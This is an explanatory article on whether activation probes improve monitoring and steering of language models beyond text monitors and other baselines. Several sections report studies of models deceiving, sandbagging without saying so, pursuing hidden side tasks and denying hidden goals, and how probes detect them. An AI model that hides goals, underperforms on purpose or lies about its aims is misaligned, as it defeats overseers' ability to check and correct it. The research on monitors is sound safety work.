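# Testing whether activation probes improve control over a language model's behaviour beyond simpler baselines

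## What is an activation probe, and what would it mean for one to add control?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a neural network computes while producing its output. Researchers fit probes to language models to estimate things the text may not show, such as whether an answer is false or whether a user is attempting misuse. Since 2023 they have also used probes to change what a model does. A program can intervene when the probe's score is high, or push the model's internal state along a direction that the probe supplies. Control here means a measured change in the model's behaviour. An accurate probe does not guarantee such a change, and if behaviour does change when a probe is used, the probe may have contributed little.

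### Layers, the residual stream and generation

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers and passes the vector through a stack of layers; Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 of them. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, describe this as a *residual stream*. Each layer takes the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

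x(next layer) = x(this layer) + what this layer computes

Each layer's attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and the rest of the layer works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the newest token into a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling rule picks one. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so a 500-token solution takes 500 runs.

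An *activation*, or hidden state, is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. An 80-layer model computes 40,000 activations while writing 500 tokens, so anyone building a probe must choose which ones to use (the *read site*). Each activation depends only on the text so far, so a program can score it while the model is still writing its answer. Changing an activation also affects later tokens, because the model attends to it when computing them and because the token it picks as a result becomes part of its input.

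### From an activation to a decision

The commonest probe is linear. Given an activation h, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The weights w are a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a single number. The product w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sigmoid σ then maps w·h + b to a value between 0 and 1, which we can treat as the probability that the case is positive. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it.

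To train the probe, a researcher freezes the model's weights, runs the model on texts with known labels (y = 1 for positive, 0 for negative) and stores the activations at the read site. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy, −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]. Li and colleagues did this with TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They rearranged it into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false, and used four fifths of the pairs to fit one probe to each attention head of the model LLaMA-7B. On the remaining fifth, the best probe classified 83.3 per cent correctly, where guessing gives 50, and many of the others did no better than guessing. The 83.3 per cent slightly overstates the best probe's accuracy, because that probe was picked from about a thousand by its score on those same pairs.

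*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a paper on probes for Google's Gemini family of models, uses a threshold τ to turn a probe's score p into a decision. If p exceeds τ, the probe fires, and the system can take a protective measure instead of continuing to generate. Lowering τ catches more of the bad cases but raises more false alarms. The *firing rate* is the share of runs, or of steps within a run, on which the probe fires.

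Papers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. A probe with a high AUROC can still be nearly useless as an alarm. Suppose a probe with an AUROC of about 0.9 has a threshold at which it flags 80 per cent of bad runs and 5 per cent of good ones. If one run in a thousand is bad, more than 98 per cent of its alarms are false.

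### One maths problem, three jobs

Suppose a model has written a solution to an algebra problem, and a probe uses the activation at the solution's last token to estimate the probability that the answer is wrong.

The probe may simply *report*. A tutoring program, for example, could print the probe's score beside the answer without changing the answer. The claim to test is that the score gives information a simpler method could not. The baseline (the simpler method or sham treatment that the probe has to beat) is therefore something like a text monitor, a classifier or language model that sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

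The probe may also *trigger* an action. For example, the program may tell the model to try again when the probe's score is above 0.7. The measure is then the number of correct final answers. Retrying will correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones however the problems are chosen, so the probe has to be compared with other rules, including random selection, that give the same number of retries.

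The probe may also supply a direction for *steering*, which means changing activations during generation. Usually the program adds a fixed vector v to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. The layer and token positions it changes are the *write site*. In the algebra case, v would point away from "wrong", along −w. Steering needs different baselines from random retries. One adds a vector of equal size in a random direction, to test whether any disturbance would work as well. The other simply instructs the model to check the arithmetic.

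We can infer little about how well a probe does one job from how well it does another. For instance, wrong solutions might tend to be long and messy, and w might partly track messiness. Such a probe could report well and even trigger retries well, since messy solutions would be worth retrying. But pushing along −w might then produce tidy solutions with the same mistakes.

However, a single probe can do all three jobs at once. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) train a logistic regression (the formula above) to separate honest from dishonest responses. It scores each token as the model writes, its decision boundary determines whether to intervene on that token, and its weights, rescaled to length one, give the direction of the push. If such a system makes a model more honest, that result alone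 does not show whether the timing or the direction caused the improvement.

### From thermometer to alarm

Probes were first used only to report on a network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and took care that the measurements never influenced the model. In ResNet-50, one of the image classifiers they studied, the probes' error in identifying the object in a picture fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest point measured.

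A layer cannot add information about a picture that its input lacked, but Alain and Bengio argued that it can put the information into a more convenient form. They compared a photograph of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file. A person would recognise the danger in time to run only from the photograph. A probe's accuracy is therefore evidence that a simple classifier can extract some fact at a given layer, but it does not show whether the rest of the network uses that fact.

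In 2023, Li and colleagues moved from measuring activations to changing them. They had found that their probes were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the answers LLaMA-7B gave, and they tried to close that gap. Their method ranks attention heads by probe accuracy, selects the best few dozen, and shifts the output of those heads along a "truthful" direction at every token. They used probes to select the heads, but in most experiments they calculated the direction more simply, by subtracting the average activation for false answers from the average for true ones.

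Later the same year, *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguished reading from control and set a separate standard of evidence for each. By its standards, predicting a concept from activations, however accurately, is evidence only of correlation. To establish a cause, an experimenter has to stimulate or suppress the activity and compare the effect with a baseline condition. The paper warned that what works for reading "may not necessarily enable controlling", but added that a reading method deserves more trust if it does enable control.

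By January 2026, probes were also monitoring live products, mainly because they are cheap to run. Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the first, as Kramár and colleagues point out, whereas a probe reuses activations the model has already computed. Google and Anthropic have both used probes as triggers. The findings of Kramár and colleagues informed the probes that Google deployed in Gemini against cyber misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, describes a system in which a linear probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check.

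A newer reason for using probes is the concern that a model's text will reveal less about its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that monitors which inspect activations have therefore become more urgent. This is a reason to expect probes to beat text monitors in future, but experiments are needed to show whether they already do.

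### Incremental control

The quantity to measure is *incremental control*: the outcome of the best policy that may use the probe, minus the outcome of the best policy that may not, at equal cost. A policy here is a complete rule for what the system does, such as "retry when the score passes 0.7" or "always retry once". In symbols,

incremental control = max V(π) over policies with the probe − max V(π) over policies without it

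where V(π) is the measured outcome of policy π, for example the share of problems solved, and both maxima run over policies within the same budget. A policy that may use the probe is free to ignore it, so the true value cannot fall below zero. An estimate can, when the policy that looked best on the tuning data does worse on new cases. An experimenter can only compare the policies actually tried, and a weak set of rivals makes any probe look good.

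The results of Li and colleagues show how much the choice of rival matters. Their main score is the share of TruthfulQA answers that are truthful multiplied by the share that are informative. In the comparison where every method could draw on 5 per cent of the questions, LLaMA-7B scored as follows, averaged over three runs:

| Policy | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the questions | 36.1 |
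| Steering | 43.5 |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 49.5 |
| Worked examples and steering | 51.4 |

Steering gains 13 points over doing nothing, but 1.9 points when added to the prompt with worked examples, which is the best policy without steering.

The definition should account for compute, because whether a probe adds control depends on how much is available. Worked examples lengthen every prompt. Steering of this kind adds almost no computation, since the fixed vector can be built into the model's weights, and a fine-tuned model takes no more compute to run than the original. If the longer prompt would take too much compute, the best alternative in the table is therefore fine-tuning, and steering beats it by 7.4 points. Compute matters for retries too. A trigger that fires on every problem may well raise the number of correct answers, but only by doubling the number of attempts. Conversely,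 a probe that only matches a text monitor's accuracy can still produce better results if the compute it saves is used for more retries.

A fair comparison between policies must also match their side effects, because otherwise a policy can look better by doing damage that the comparison doesn't measure. On TruthfulQA, a model could achieve perfect truthfulness by answering "I have no comment" to everything, which is why the main score also counts informativeness. When Li and colleagues steered Vicuna, a chat model derived from LLaMA, the share of truthful answers rose from 55.6 to 88.6 per cent, but the combined score rose less, from 51.5 to 74.0. Dividing the combined score by the truthful share implies that informative answers fell from about 93 per cent to about 84. Herbster and colleagues found that adding the same vector at every token reduced general ability more, and produced more repetition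 in long conversations, than intervening only on tokens beyond the probe's boundary.

Side effects are easiest to compare when one can fix them in advance. Before testing two text-based safeguards against each other, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that each would refuse 0.1 per cent of a standard collection of ordinary conversations. The difference in robustness therefore could not come from one safeguard refusing more often. However, the more robust safeguard cost about 50 per cent more to run.

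This way of judging probes is part of a wider argument about interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field should judge its work by the decisions and interventions it makes possible. It defines an *insight* as a finding about a model, and an *action* as a decision that people would not have made without the insight and that is aimed at a goal outside interpretability. For actions that alter a model's output, the paper asks for "marginal leverage" over simpler methods such as prompting or fine-tuning, and for evidence that the model keeps its unrelated abilities. It also criticises researchers for too often comparing interpretability methods only with one another. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* made a similar case in late 2025,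 advising researchers to start with the simplest methods and add complexity only if those fail. Its list of simple methods includes probing and steering as well as prompting, so a probe can be either the method being tested or the baseline.

Incremental control is a stricter version of marginal leverage because it also fixes the budget. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, which they attribute to the computer scientist David Bau, that curiosity is a sufficient reason to pursue a technique because nobody can yet say which techniques will prove useful. They accept that not all work must lead to action at once. This argument supports using a probe as Alain and Bengio did, to find out what a layer contains. It gives much weaker support to a probe installed to make a model solve more problems or tell fewer lies, because whoever installs it has already chosen the outcome and can measure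 it with and without the probe.

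## Does a probe reveal anything that the text and the output probabilities do not?

A probe can be used to decide when to intervene on a model. If a text monitor flags the same runs, replacing it with the probe leaves the outcome unchanged, and the probe's only possible advantage is that it takes less compute. Before a probe is used this way, it should therefore be shown to improve predictions of the behaviour beyond what the text and the model's output probabilities already allow.

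As Alain and Bengio illustrated with a photograph of a lion, a layer can make information easier to use but cannot add any that its input lacked. That limit applies only to facts about the text. Whether a model believes its own answer also depends on its weights, which a text monitor cannot access. Two models can therefore give the same denial when only one of them is sincere. A probe may outperform a text monitor because the activations make a hard inference easy, or because they contain information about the model that is missing from the transcript.

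### Baselines, from weakest to strongest

The baselines below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. A TF-IDF classifier counts how often each word occurs, gives rare words more weight and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens.

| Baseline | What it uses | What a probe's win over it shows |
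|---|---|---|
| Majority class | The commonest label | The probe separates the classes at all |
| Length and format | Number of characters or turns, position in the text | The probe does more than pick out long or oddly laid-out texts |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | Which words occur, and how often | The signal goes beyond vocabulary |
| Trained text classifier | The text and labelled examples | The fact is easier to learn from activations than from text, given that much data |
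| Token probabilities, entropy | The model's confidence in what it writes | The signal goes beyond hesitancy |
| Asking the model | Its probabilities of "Yes" and "No" to a direct question | The activations hold something that the model's answer does not express |
| Prompted judge | Another language model's reading of the transcript | The activations hold something that a capable reader misses |

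A probe's apparent advantage depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) tests classifiers that assign descriptions to one of ten emotions. Guessing is right 10 per cent of the time, and a classifier using word counts is right 54.6 per cent of the time. A probe on the model's initial token embeddings, before any layer has combined the words, reaches 54.5 per cent, and a probe at layer 11 reaches 63.6 per cent. The layer-11 probe is therefore about 54 percentage points better than guessing and 9 points better than word counts.

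Several well-known results shrink in the same way. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that simple features of the input can reach the *floor*, and the score that the full input permits the *ceiling*. A probe's result then becomes the share of the gap that it closes:

share closed = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one study that Garg rechecked, probes identified a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only short word sequences from the conversations reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so on Garg's reading the result neither establishes nor rules out that the model represents its users.

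Another study had claimed that models represent whether a statement is true. For statements such as "one number is larger than another", a classifier that sees only the text reaches an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe can add almost nothing. But when Garg trained the text classifier on the number statements and tested it on Spanish–English translations, its accuracy fell to 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97. The probes closed 94 per cent of the gap between the text classifier's accuracy and a perfect score. Testing on a new kind of text is harder than testing on held-out examples of the old kind, because vocabulary learned on one topic seldom helps with the next.

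A fair comparison also puts as much effort into the baseline as into the probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a method based on activations detects toxic text with an AUROC of 0.952. Word counts reach 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000, so the extra data cuts the lead from 12 points to 5. On sentiment, activations keep a lead of 13 points. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) is a good example of a thorough baseline. It tests four ways to recognise unsafe prompts from the text (single words, word pairs, sequences of three to five characters, and the character count alone) and compares its probes with the best of them.

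*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) likewise compares each probe with the strongest of four baselines built from the question alone. The probe reads the activation at the last token of the question, before the model writes anything, and predicts whether the model will refuse or confidently give a wrong answer. On the main benchmark of 784 questions, the probe's accuracy exceeds the best baseline's by 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B the lead is 2.2 points, which is within the variation between test folds.

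The ranking changes when the task is to predict whether an answer will be *correct*. For Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beats the baseline by at most 3 points, and it does worse than the baseline on the obscure questions. For Llama 3.2 3B, tested on two other question sets, the probe leads by 21 to 25 points. A larger Qwen model has nearly the same margin as the small one, so size does not explain the difference. Kazei suggests the cause is a stage of Llama's training that taught it to refuse questions it would otherwise get confidently wrong. Whatever the cause, how much a probe helps on one model is poor evidence of how much it will help on another.

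Token probabilities were a weak baseline in this experiment. Qwen gave its tokens an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. The five wrong answers with the highest averages were at about 0.95. Refusals also had high token probabilities, since the wording of a refusal can be very predictable.

A capable language model that reads the transcript is a much harder baseline for a probe to beat. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* reports that the safety organisation's best deception probes did about as well as GPT-4o did when asked whether a response was deceptive. The researchers tuned the probes more than the GPT-4o judge, so GPT-4o might have done better than the probes with equal tuning.

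Newer and much larger probes do score higher than language-model judges. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ordinary computer tasks and instructed some of them to pursue a hidden side task as well. They then tested whether probes trained on about 153,000 labelled transcripts could distinguish steps taken after the side task began from innocent ones. On two collections of tasks, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7 and 98.0 per cent, compared with 97.7 and 97.6 per cent for the strongest language-model judges, which saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning.

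A lead of one point or less in AUROC can hide a large difference in practice, because AUROC averages over every possible threshold and an alarm uses only one. At a threshold that flags 1 per cent of innocent steps, the best probe on the agent Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than the judge Kimi K3. The comparison somewhat favours the probes, because they learned from labelled transcripts while the judges had only a prompt. The judges served by Anthropic and OpenAI also blocked so many requests that they scored below the best open-weight ones. The result shows that a well-trained probe can outperform a prompted judge that reads the actions. A text classifier trained on the same transcripts would be a fairer baseline.

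### Checking that the probe has not fitted noise

A probe has thousands of weights and often only a few hundred training examples, so it can fit even random labels. The simplest check is to shuffle the training labels, fit the probe again in the same way and score it on held-out cases. If the procedure is sound, accuracy should be close to chance. In the emotion experiment it was 10.6 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

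The shuffled-label result is sometimes well above nominal chance, and it should then be the baseline. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained a probe to sort conversations into five types, where guessing would give 20 per cent. The probe reached about 29 per cent with shuffled labels and 50.6 per cent with the real ones. It therefore beat the shuffled baseline by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 31 over nominal chance.

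Shuffling tests the fitting procedure, while replacing the probe's weights with a random vector and repeating the analysis, including any search over layers, tests the resulting direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, show why each claim needs its own random-vector test. They built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was talking to a real user or an AI evaluator. At its best layer, the direction separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models, and a random direction did not match that.

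The score from this direction carried information about the kind of prompt but almost none about whether the model would *say* that it was being tested. The strongest rank correlation in any model was 0.188, where 1 is perfect agreement. Random directions produced peak correlations of similar size, and in four of the six models they produced larger ones.

Searching over layers also biases the comparison in the probe's favour. Kazei reports the probe's best result from 29 layers and the baseline's best from four text classifiers, so the probe has more chances to score well by luck. Kazei therefore distrusts margins within a couple of points of zero. Mendi and Bent avoid this by choosing the layer on the training data alone and using the test cases only once.

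Shuffled labels cannot reveal a probe that learns a consistent but irrelevant rule, such as a fixed answer for each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a check for this. ("Control" has its ordinary experimental sense in their title.) They were studying probes that label each word's part of speech. For the check, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one:

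| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good until they are tested on random tags, which shows how much the neural network probe can memorise. This method is limited because selectivity assumes that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe, when the representations may contribute to it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe got 74 per cent of such tags right and so ranked as the least selective, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way.

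The idea is still useful when a nuisance variable is easy to identify. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning will work when patched into another run. States from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The paper therefore compares the probes with controls whose labels are shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes beat the controls by an average AUROC of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, and position cannot explain this difference.

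### Adding the probe to a text monitor

Passing these checks shows that the probe reads something real. It may still be something that the text monitor already has. The direct test is to give a predictor the monitor's score, add the probe's score, and see whether the predictions improve. With t for the text monitor's score, s for the probe's and y = 1 for a bad run, one fits two logistic regressions:

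text only: P(y = 1) = σ(a + b·t)

text and probe: P(y = 1) = σ(a′ + b′·t + c·s)

The gain is the fall in average cross-entropy, or the rise in AUROC, from the first line to the second. It has to be measured on held-out cases, because adding a variable can never worsen the cross-entropy on the data used for fitting. The scores t and s should also come from cases that neither classifier was trained on. An overfitted probe performs better on its training data than on new cases, so the regression would give its score too much weight.

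A probe can be less accurate than a text monitor and still catch bad runs that the monitor misses, so the difference in their accuracy doesn't show whether the probe adds anything. Suppose 100 runs are bad, and the monitor catches 80 while the probe catches 60. If 15 of the probe's 60 are among the 20 that the monitor missed, using both catches 95, with some extra false alarms. A probe that catches 80 adds nothing if the monitor already catches the same runs.

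Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) proposed this form of the test in *Conditional probing*, to compare the layers of a network. They trained one probe on a word's initial embedding joined to the later activation, and another on the embedding joined to a list of zeros, and took the difference between their results. For the second layer of the language model ELMo, this gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the embedding. Subtracting the result of a probe on the embedding alone from that of a probe on the layer alone gave only 0.16 bits, because it also deducted information that the embedding supplied but the layer had lost.

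Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*, make the same kind of comparison for deception. Their black-box monitor has no access to activations, while their white-box monitor also receives the probe's reading at each token. The *black-to-white performance boost* is the improvement from the first to the second. They describe the boosts from existing deception probes as "weak but encouraging". No fitted coefficient sets how much weight the monitor gives the probe's readings, so a weak boost could mean that the probe adds little or that the monitor uses the readings badly.

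A regression of this kind gave a clearer negative result. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) compared a probe with the model's own verdict, using a version of ChatGPT-4o. They asked the model whether a passage contained, for example, harassment, and measured how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". They fitted the probe to the activation at the last token of the same prompt, then froze it and trained a second classifier on both scores. This classifier did not substantially outperform the better of the two scores.

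This seems to clash with Tillman and Mossing's main recommendation, which is to ask the model and probe it together. Their summary reports that the combination improves on either method alone. The explanation is that asking the question changes the activations the probe reads, perhaps by leading the model to gather the relevant information at the final token. A probe fitted there needs far fewer labelled examples than one fitted to the passage alone, and with enough examples it also beats the model's stated verdict. Adding that verdict to the probe's output then helps little.

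Probes had the clearest advantage over asking the model on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen because GPT-4o struggles with them. Every kind of probe was much better than the model's own verdict at telling its wrong answers from its right ones. Tillman and Mossing think they underestimated how well asking can work, because they spent little effort on how they worded the prompt and did not let the model reason first. They also report anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for content moderation matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks.

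Combining a probe with a separate text classifier may work better than combining it with the model's own answer. *Activation Monitoring* compares probes with trained safety classifiers and finds that they are about equally good and that their errors are uncorrelated. Combining two monitors should help most when they are equally good and fail on different cases. The model's answer comes from the same computation that the probe reads, so it is less surprising that those two fail together.

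### Cases where the words do not give the answer away

The incremental test is uninformative if every transcript plainly states the behaviour, because every method will find it. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measures how much probes depend on such statements when detecting sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In these experiments, the evidence is often in a system prompt or the model's written reasoning. Removing these passages, as researchers routinely do before testing text monitors, lowered the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

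The study also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. On these models, the probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 on unfiltered transcripts. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is about chance. The lack of any mention may not explain the whole drop, because a model trained to underperform may do so through different internal processes from a model told to. Even so, the probe would not reliably detect a model that sandbags without saying so.

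*The Illusion of Intent* found an even steeper fall for probes that detect malicious requests, whose AUROC dropped from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the most predictive words were deleted. That is far below chance. The probes now ranked harmless prompts above malicious ones in over 90% of pairs, so the deletion did more than remove evidence. The result shows that the perfect score depended on vocabulary, but it is less clear that the activations held no other information the probes could have used.

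A cleaner test uses cases that cannot be decided from vocabulary alone. One such experiment used an imaginary login system in which three failed attempts lock the account and logging out resets the count. About 4,000 synthetic transcripts listed events without naming the resulting state, and a probe on the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B predicted which of six states the session had reached. The probe was right 88.6 per cent of the time, compared with 76.9 per cent for a classifier working from the transcript. In cases where the same events could lead to different states depending on their order, no method that ignores order can exceed 60.4 per cent. The probe scored 80.8 per cent on these cases, and a word-count classifier scored 53 per cent.

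That rules out a mere keyword counter, but the answer can still be worked out from the text alone, since a short program that replayed the events under the rules would be right every time. The probe also failed to distinguish two failed attempts from a locked account, which requires counting to three. It scored 50.8 per cent on the order-dependent cases, and its wrong answers came with 79 to 93 per cent confidence. To find out whether the model had stored a wrong count or no count, the experimenter trained two more probes on separate halves of the data and compared them on the cases that the original probe had got wrong. They agreed on only 34 per cent of these cases, which suggests that the model had stored no count and that the probes were guessing.

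The probe's large advantage over a text classifier in *Why2Speak* should be discounted in a similar way. Mendi and Bent had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation, reason in writing, and then either speak or stay silent. Before the reasoning began, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, against 0.631 for a classifier using word counts, and the margins of error overlapped. At the end of the reasoning, the probe reached 0.976. However, the word-count classifier saw only the conversation, while the probe used activations that came after several hundred words of reasoning towards a decision. Mendi and Bent warn that a late probe may only recover the explanation just written. A text monitor that also read the reasoning might do as well.

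A second result avoids that flaw. After the model was fine-tuned to decide immediately, with no written reasoning, a probe on the activation at the end of the prompt predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for word counts. The probe could not have copied an explanation, because the model had not written one. But the next token was the decision itself, so the model's output probabilities at that point should predict it about equally well. The probe therefore outperformed the text baseline, but not necessarily the output probabilities.

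The same holds where text monitors have the least evidence to work with. Hollinsworth and colleagues took eight versions of a Qwen model, each fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. They asked each version about its own goal and about goals it did not have, so a false denial and a true one could read exactly alike. Their probe's median AUROC across the eight versions was 90.8 per cent, which no one reading only the denials could have matched. On one version, trained to underperform in mathematics, the probe scored only 63 per cent.

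But the researchers also tried a score that needs no activations. After the denial, they added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the model's probabilities of admitting and denying the lie. This comparison had a median AUROC of 91.3 per cent. The output probabilities therefore contained information that the text did not, and anyone with access to them could have used it without training a probe. The two scores have similar medians but may not catch the same lies, and only fitting them together on held-out denials would settle that.

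## Why can a probe that detects a problem almost perfectly fail to prevent it?

A probe can outperform every text monitor and still not help decide when to intervene, because it may predict the wrong thing. Suppose a model makes a slip halfway through an arithmetic problem, and a probe detects it. The model may still correct the slip, or it might have got the problem wrong even without it. If a program prompts the model to try again, the new answer may be no better. A probe trained to predict one of these things, such as whether a slip has occurred, won't necessarily predict the others.

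### Four things a probe can predict

| Target | What the training label records | In the arithmetic example |
|---|---|---|
| Situation | What the context contains | An earlier step is wrong |
| Behaviour | What the model does next | The model builds on the wrong step |
| Failure | Whether the run ends badly if nobody intervenes | The final answer is wrong |
| Effect of intervening | Whether the intervention changes the outcome | A retry turns the wrong answer into a right one |

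Only the effect of intervening bears directly on control. Let Y₀ = 1 if a run ends well without the intervention, and Y₁ = 1 if it ends well with it. For runs with activation h, the expected gain from intervening is

gain(h) = P(Y₁ = 1 | h) − P(Y₀ = 1 | h) = P(rescued | h) − P(broken | h)

An intervention rescues a run if it changes the outcome from wrong to right, and breaks a run if it does the reverse. The best policy intervenes wherever the expected benefit of rescuing runs exceeds the expected harm of breaking them. A failure probe estimates P(Y₀ = 0 | h), the probability that a run with activations h goes wrong without the intervention. This is only an upper limit on P(rescued | h), because the intervention may not fix every failing run. The probe also doesn't estimate how often the intervention would break runs that would otherwise have gone right.

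The difference between detecting a problem and preventing it matters less when the system can respond in a way that works regardless of what the model would have done. If a user asks for help with a cyberattack, for example, the system can refuse, so detecting the request is nearly enough. Detection helps much less when the remedy is to ask the same model to do better.

### A detector of injected errors

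Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) separate detection from failure prediction most cleanly, in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*. They generated 500 arithmetic word problems of two to four steps and used them to make 1,400 traces, which are conversations that solve one step per turn. Every step was right in 500 of the traces. In the other 900, a program replaced one of the assistant's earlier answers with a wrong one and carried the error through the steps that followed. The five types of error were adding one, using the wrong operation, using the wrong unit, multiplying by ten, and taking (100 − p) per cent instead of p per cent.

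In all five models tested, a linear probe distinguished corrupted contexts from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. Its AUROC stayed above 0.91 on types of error it had not seen in training. Measures of the model's uncertainty, such as entropy, reached at most 0.694.

Goel and colleagues then used the same probes to predict failure on corrupted traces only. They counted a failure when the model solved the clean version of a problem but not the corrupted one. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than chance. They had also predicted in advance that a probe firing at several steps in a row would be a better sign of failure than a single high score, but neither was useful for predicting failure.

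The probe had learned to give every corrupted trace the same label, so its training did not teach it to rank those traces by outcome. The result shows that a probe can detect corruption well without being able to predict failure. The activations may still contain information about failure, but Goel and colleagues did not test this by training a probe on that label. Failures were also scarce. The models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the clean problems, so at most 31 per cent of the corrupted traces could count as failures, and the paper gives no margin of error for these scores.

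The experiment also used the probe to trigger three repairs. The counts below are for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 corrupted traces, summed over the five types of error.

| Repair when the probe fires | Rescued | Broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add an instruction to recheck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Have the model redo the previous step | 21 | 16 | +7.7 points |
| Sample several next steps and keep the one with the lowest error score | 4 | 1 | +4.6 points |

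On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling several next steps rescued four traces and broke none. These numbers are small, and if rescues and breaks were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 21 to 16 would occur about half the time.

The probe could hardly have helped as a trigger here, because it fired on 96 to 100 per cent of the corrupted traces. A rule that always intervened would have treated almost the same ones. To do better, the trigger would have had to distinguish the 21 traces that a repair rescued from the 16 that a repair broke, but both groups were corrupted.

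Redoing the previous step cut the probe's firing rate to between 32 and 39 per cent, with no matching gain in accuracy. Goel and colleagues take this as evidence that the direction the probe reads is not the immediate cause of the wrong answers. A simpler explanation is that the probe fired less because most of the injected errors were gone, but the model still could not solve most of the problems. The errors had lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 points, so removing them all could recover only about that much.

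### Mistaking the situation for the coming action

A probe that detects the situation a model is in can also appear to predict what the model will do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of detecting a harmful act before a model commits it. They describe the set-ups more fully in *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, a post on Zenity Labs, a security company's research blog.

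In one test, researchers gave the same prompts to the ordinary Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and to a version fine-tuned to be misaligned. They took the difference between the two models' average activations as a "misalignment" direction, which separated the models with an AUROC of 1.000. They then used it to look for misbehaviour in the ordinary model. The score never crossed the alarm threshold, either in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe answer whose opening the researchers had written, or in 143 audited contexts taken just before the model's turn. The direction encodes which model is running, because that was the only difference when it was built. The alarm was useless at the threshold they had set, though a lower one might have caught something.

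The next test used only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers wrote 500 questions about medicine, law and security, each with a subtly harmful answer. They supplied between 15 and 55 per cent of that answer and let the model continue. A probe at the last supplied token predicted whether the model would continue the harmful advice or correct itself. The model corrected itself about 76 per cent of the time. The best probe had an AUC of 0.801 and was 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always predicting a correction.

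Accuracy can understate how informative a probe's score is when one outcome is three times as common as the other, because even an informative score will seldom change the best guess. The AUC of 0.801 shows that the activations did predict behaviour to some extent. A more serious problem is that a probe trained on one subject gave no improvement on another in five of the six pairings. The same activations identified the subject with an AUC of 0.999, so the probe may have relied on what the conversation was about.

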